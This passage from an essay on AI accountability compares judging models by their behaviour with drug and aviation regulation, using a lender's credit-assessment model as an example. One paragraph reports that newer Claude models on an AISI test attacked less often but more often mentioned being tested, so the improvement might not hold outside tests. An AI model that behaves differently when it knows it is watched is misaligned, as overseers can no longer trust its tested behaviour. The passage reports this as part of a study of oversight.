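One could conclude that purchasers should stop looking for explanations and judge systems by what they do. This conclusion extends London's argument about aspirin to buyers, since patients take drugs and airlines fly aircraft without checking the science or engineering behind them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives this view some support, because queries are easy to repeat and work on any kind of model. The evidence on models' stated reasons also supports it. AISI learned more from watching Mythos 5 act than from asking it questions.

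People who buy drugs and aircraft rely on regulators as well as on how the products behave. The regulators inspect the factories and review trial data and designs that the buyers never see. Buyers can do without these details because someone independent has examined them. For most AI systems, no regulator has yet done this.

A manufacturer also can't change a tablet's active ingredient overnight and keep selling it under the same name, so a five-year-old trial still applies to today's tablet. None of the nine AI companies in Abraham and Bucknall's study even lets an outsider confirm that the model in use is the one it tested. Six also have terms that forbid or could discourage independent benchmarking.

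Unlike a drug, a model may behave differently because it is being tested. When AISI replayed its test on newer Claude models, they attacked less often but more often mentioned that they were being tested. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear outside a test.

Finally, drug regulators and aviation authorities collect reports of harm from many users. After Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, investigators used the flight recorders to trace both accidents to the same automatic system, which Boeing had left out of the pilots' manuals. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. The airlines had been relying on certified behaviour, and investigators needed recorded evidence and an explanation of the fault to show what had to change. A lender that discovers the savings error has no similar way to warn other lenders, and its logs may not contain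 enough information to establish the cause.

Checking a model's behaviour can still be enough to oversee it for some tasks. The statement reader does a narrow job, and an officer can check its answer against the document within minutes. If the lender keeps the same version and checks a random sample every month, it may not need to know much about how the model works. The credit score is less suited to this approach, because repayment results arrive late or never, and good average performance doesn't provide the reasons that refused applicants are entitled to.

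### What the trainers cannot see

The companies that train models, in turn, see little or nothing of how the models are used. The language model's maker may receive the bank statement and the prompt, but it doesn't see the credit score, the threshold or the officer's decision, and it may not know that the request concerns a loan. A company that publishes its model's weights can't see what people do with the copies they download.

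Developers may not know how their customers use a model, which limits how well they can explain or test it. If a model mistakes savings for debt, a lender using it might wrongly refuse people loans, while a budgeting app would only show an incorrect chart. The developer could have every training example and still not realise that the mistake was leading to refused loans. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors also can't properly judge a system's effects on society without knowing how people use it.

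Only the lender knows both what the system reported and what the applicant's documents show, but it must rely on the vendor or the model's maker to retrain the system. When the lender finds an error, it should send the vendor a case that reproduces it, with the date, the correct answer and, if known, the version. The case could use an invented statement with the same pattern of transfers to avoid disclosing the applicant's finances. The vendor can then determine whether the fault is in its own prompt and training or in the language model, and pass the case on to the model's maker if necessary.
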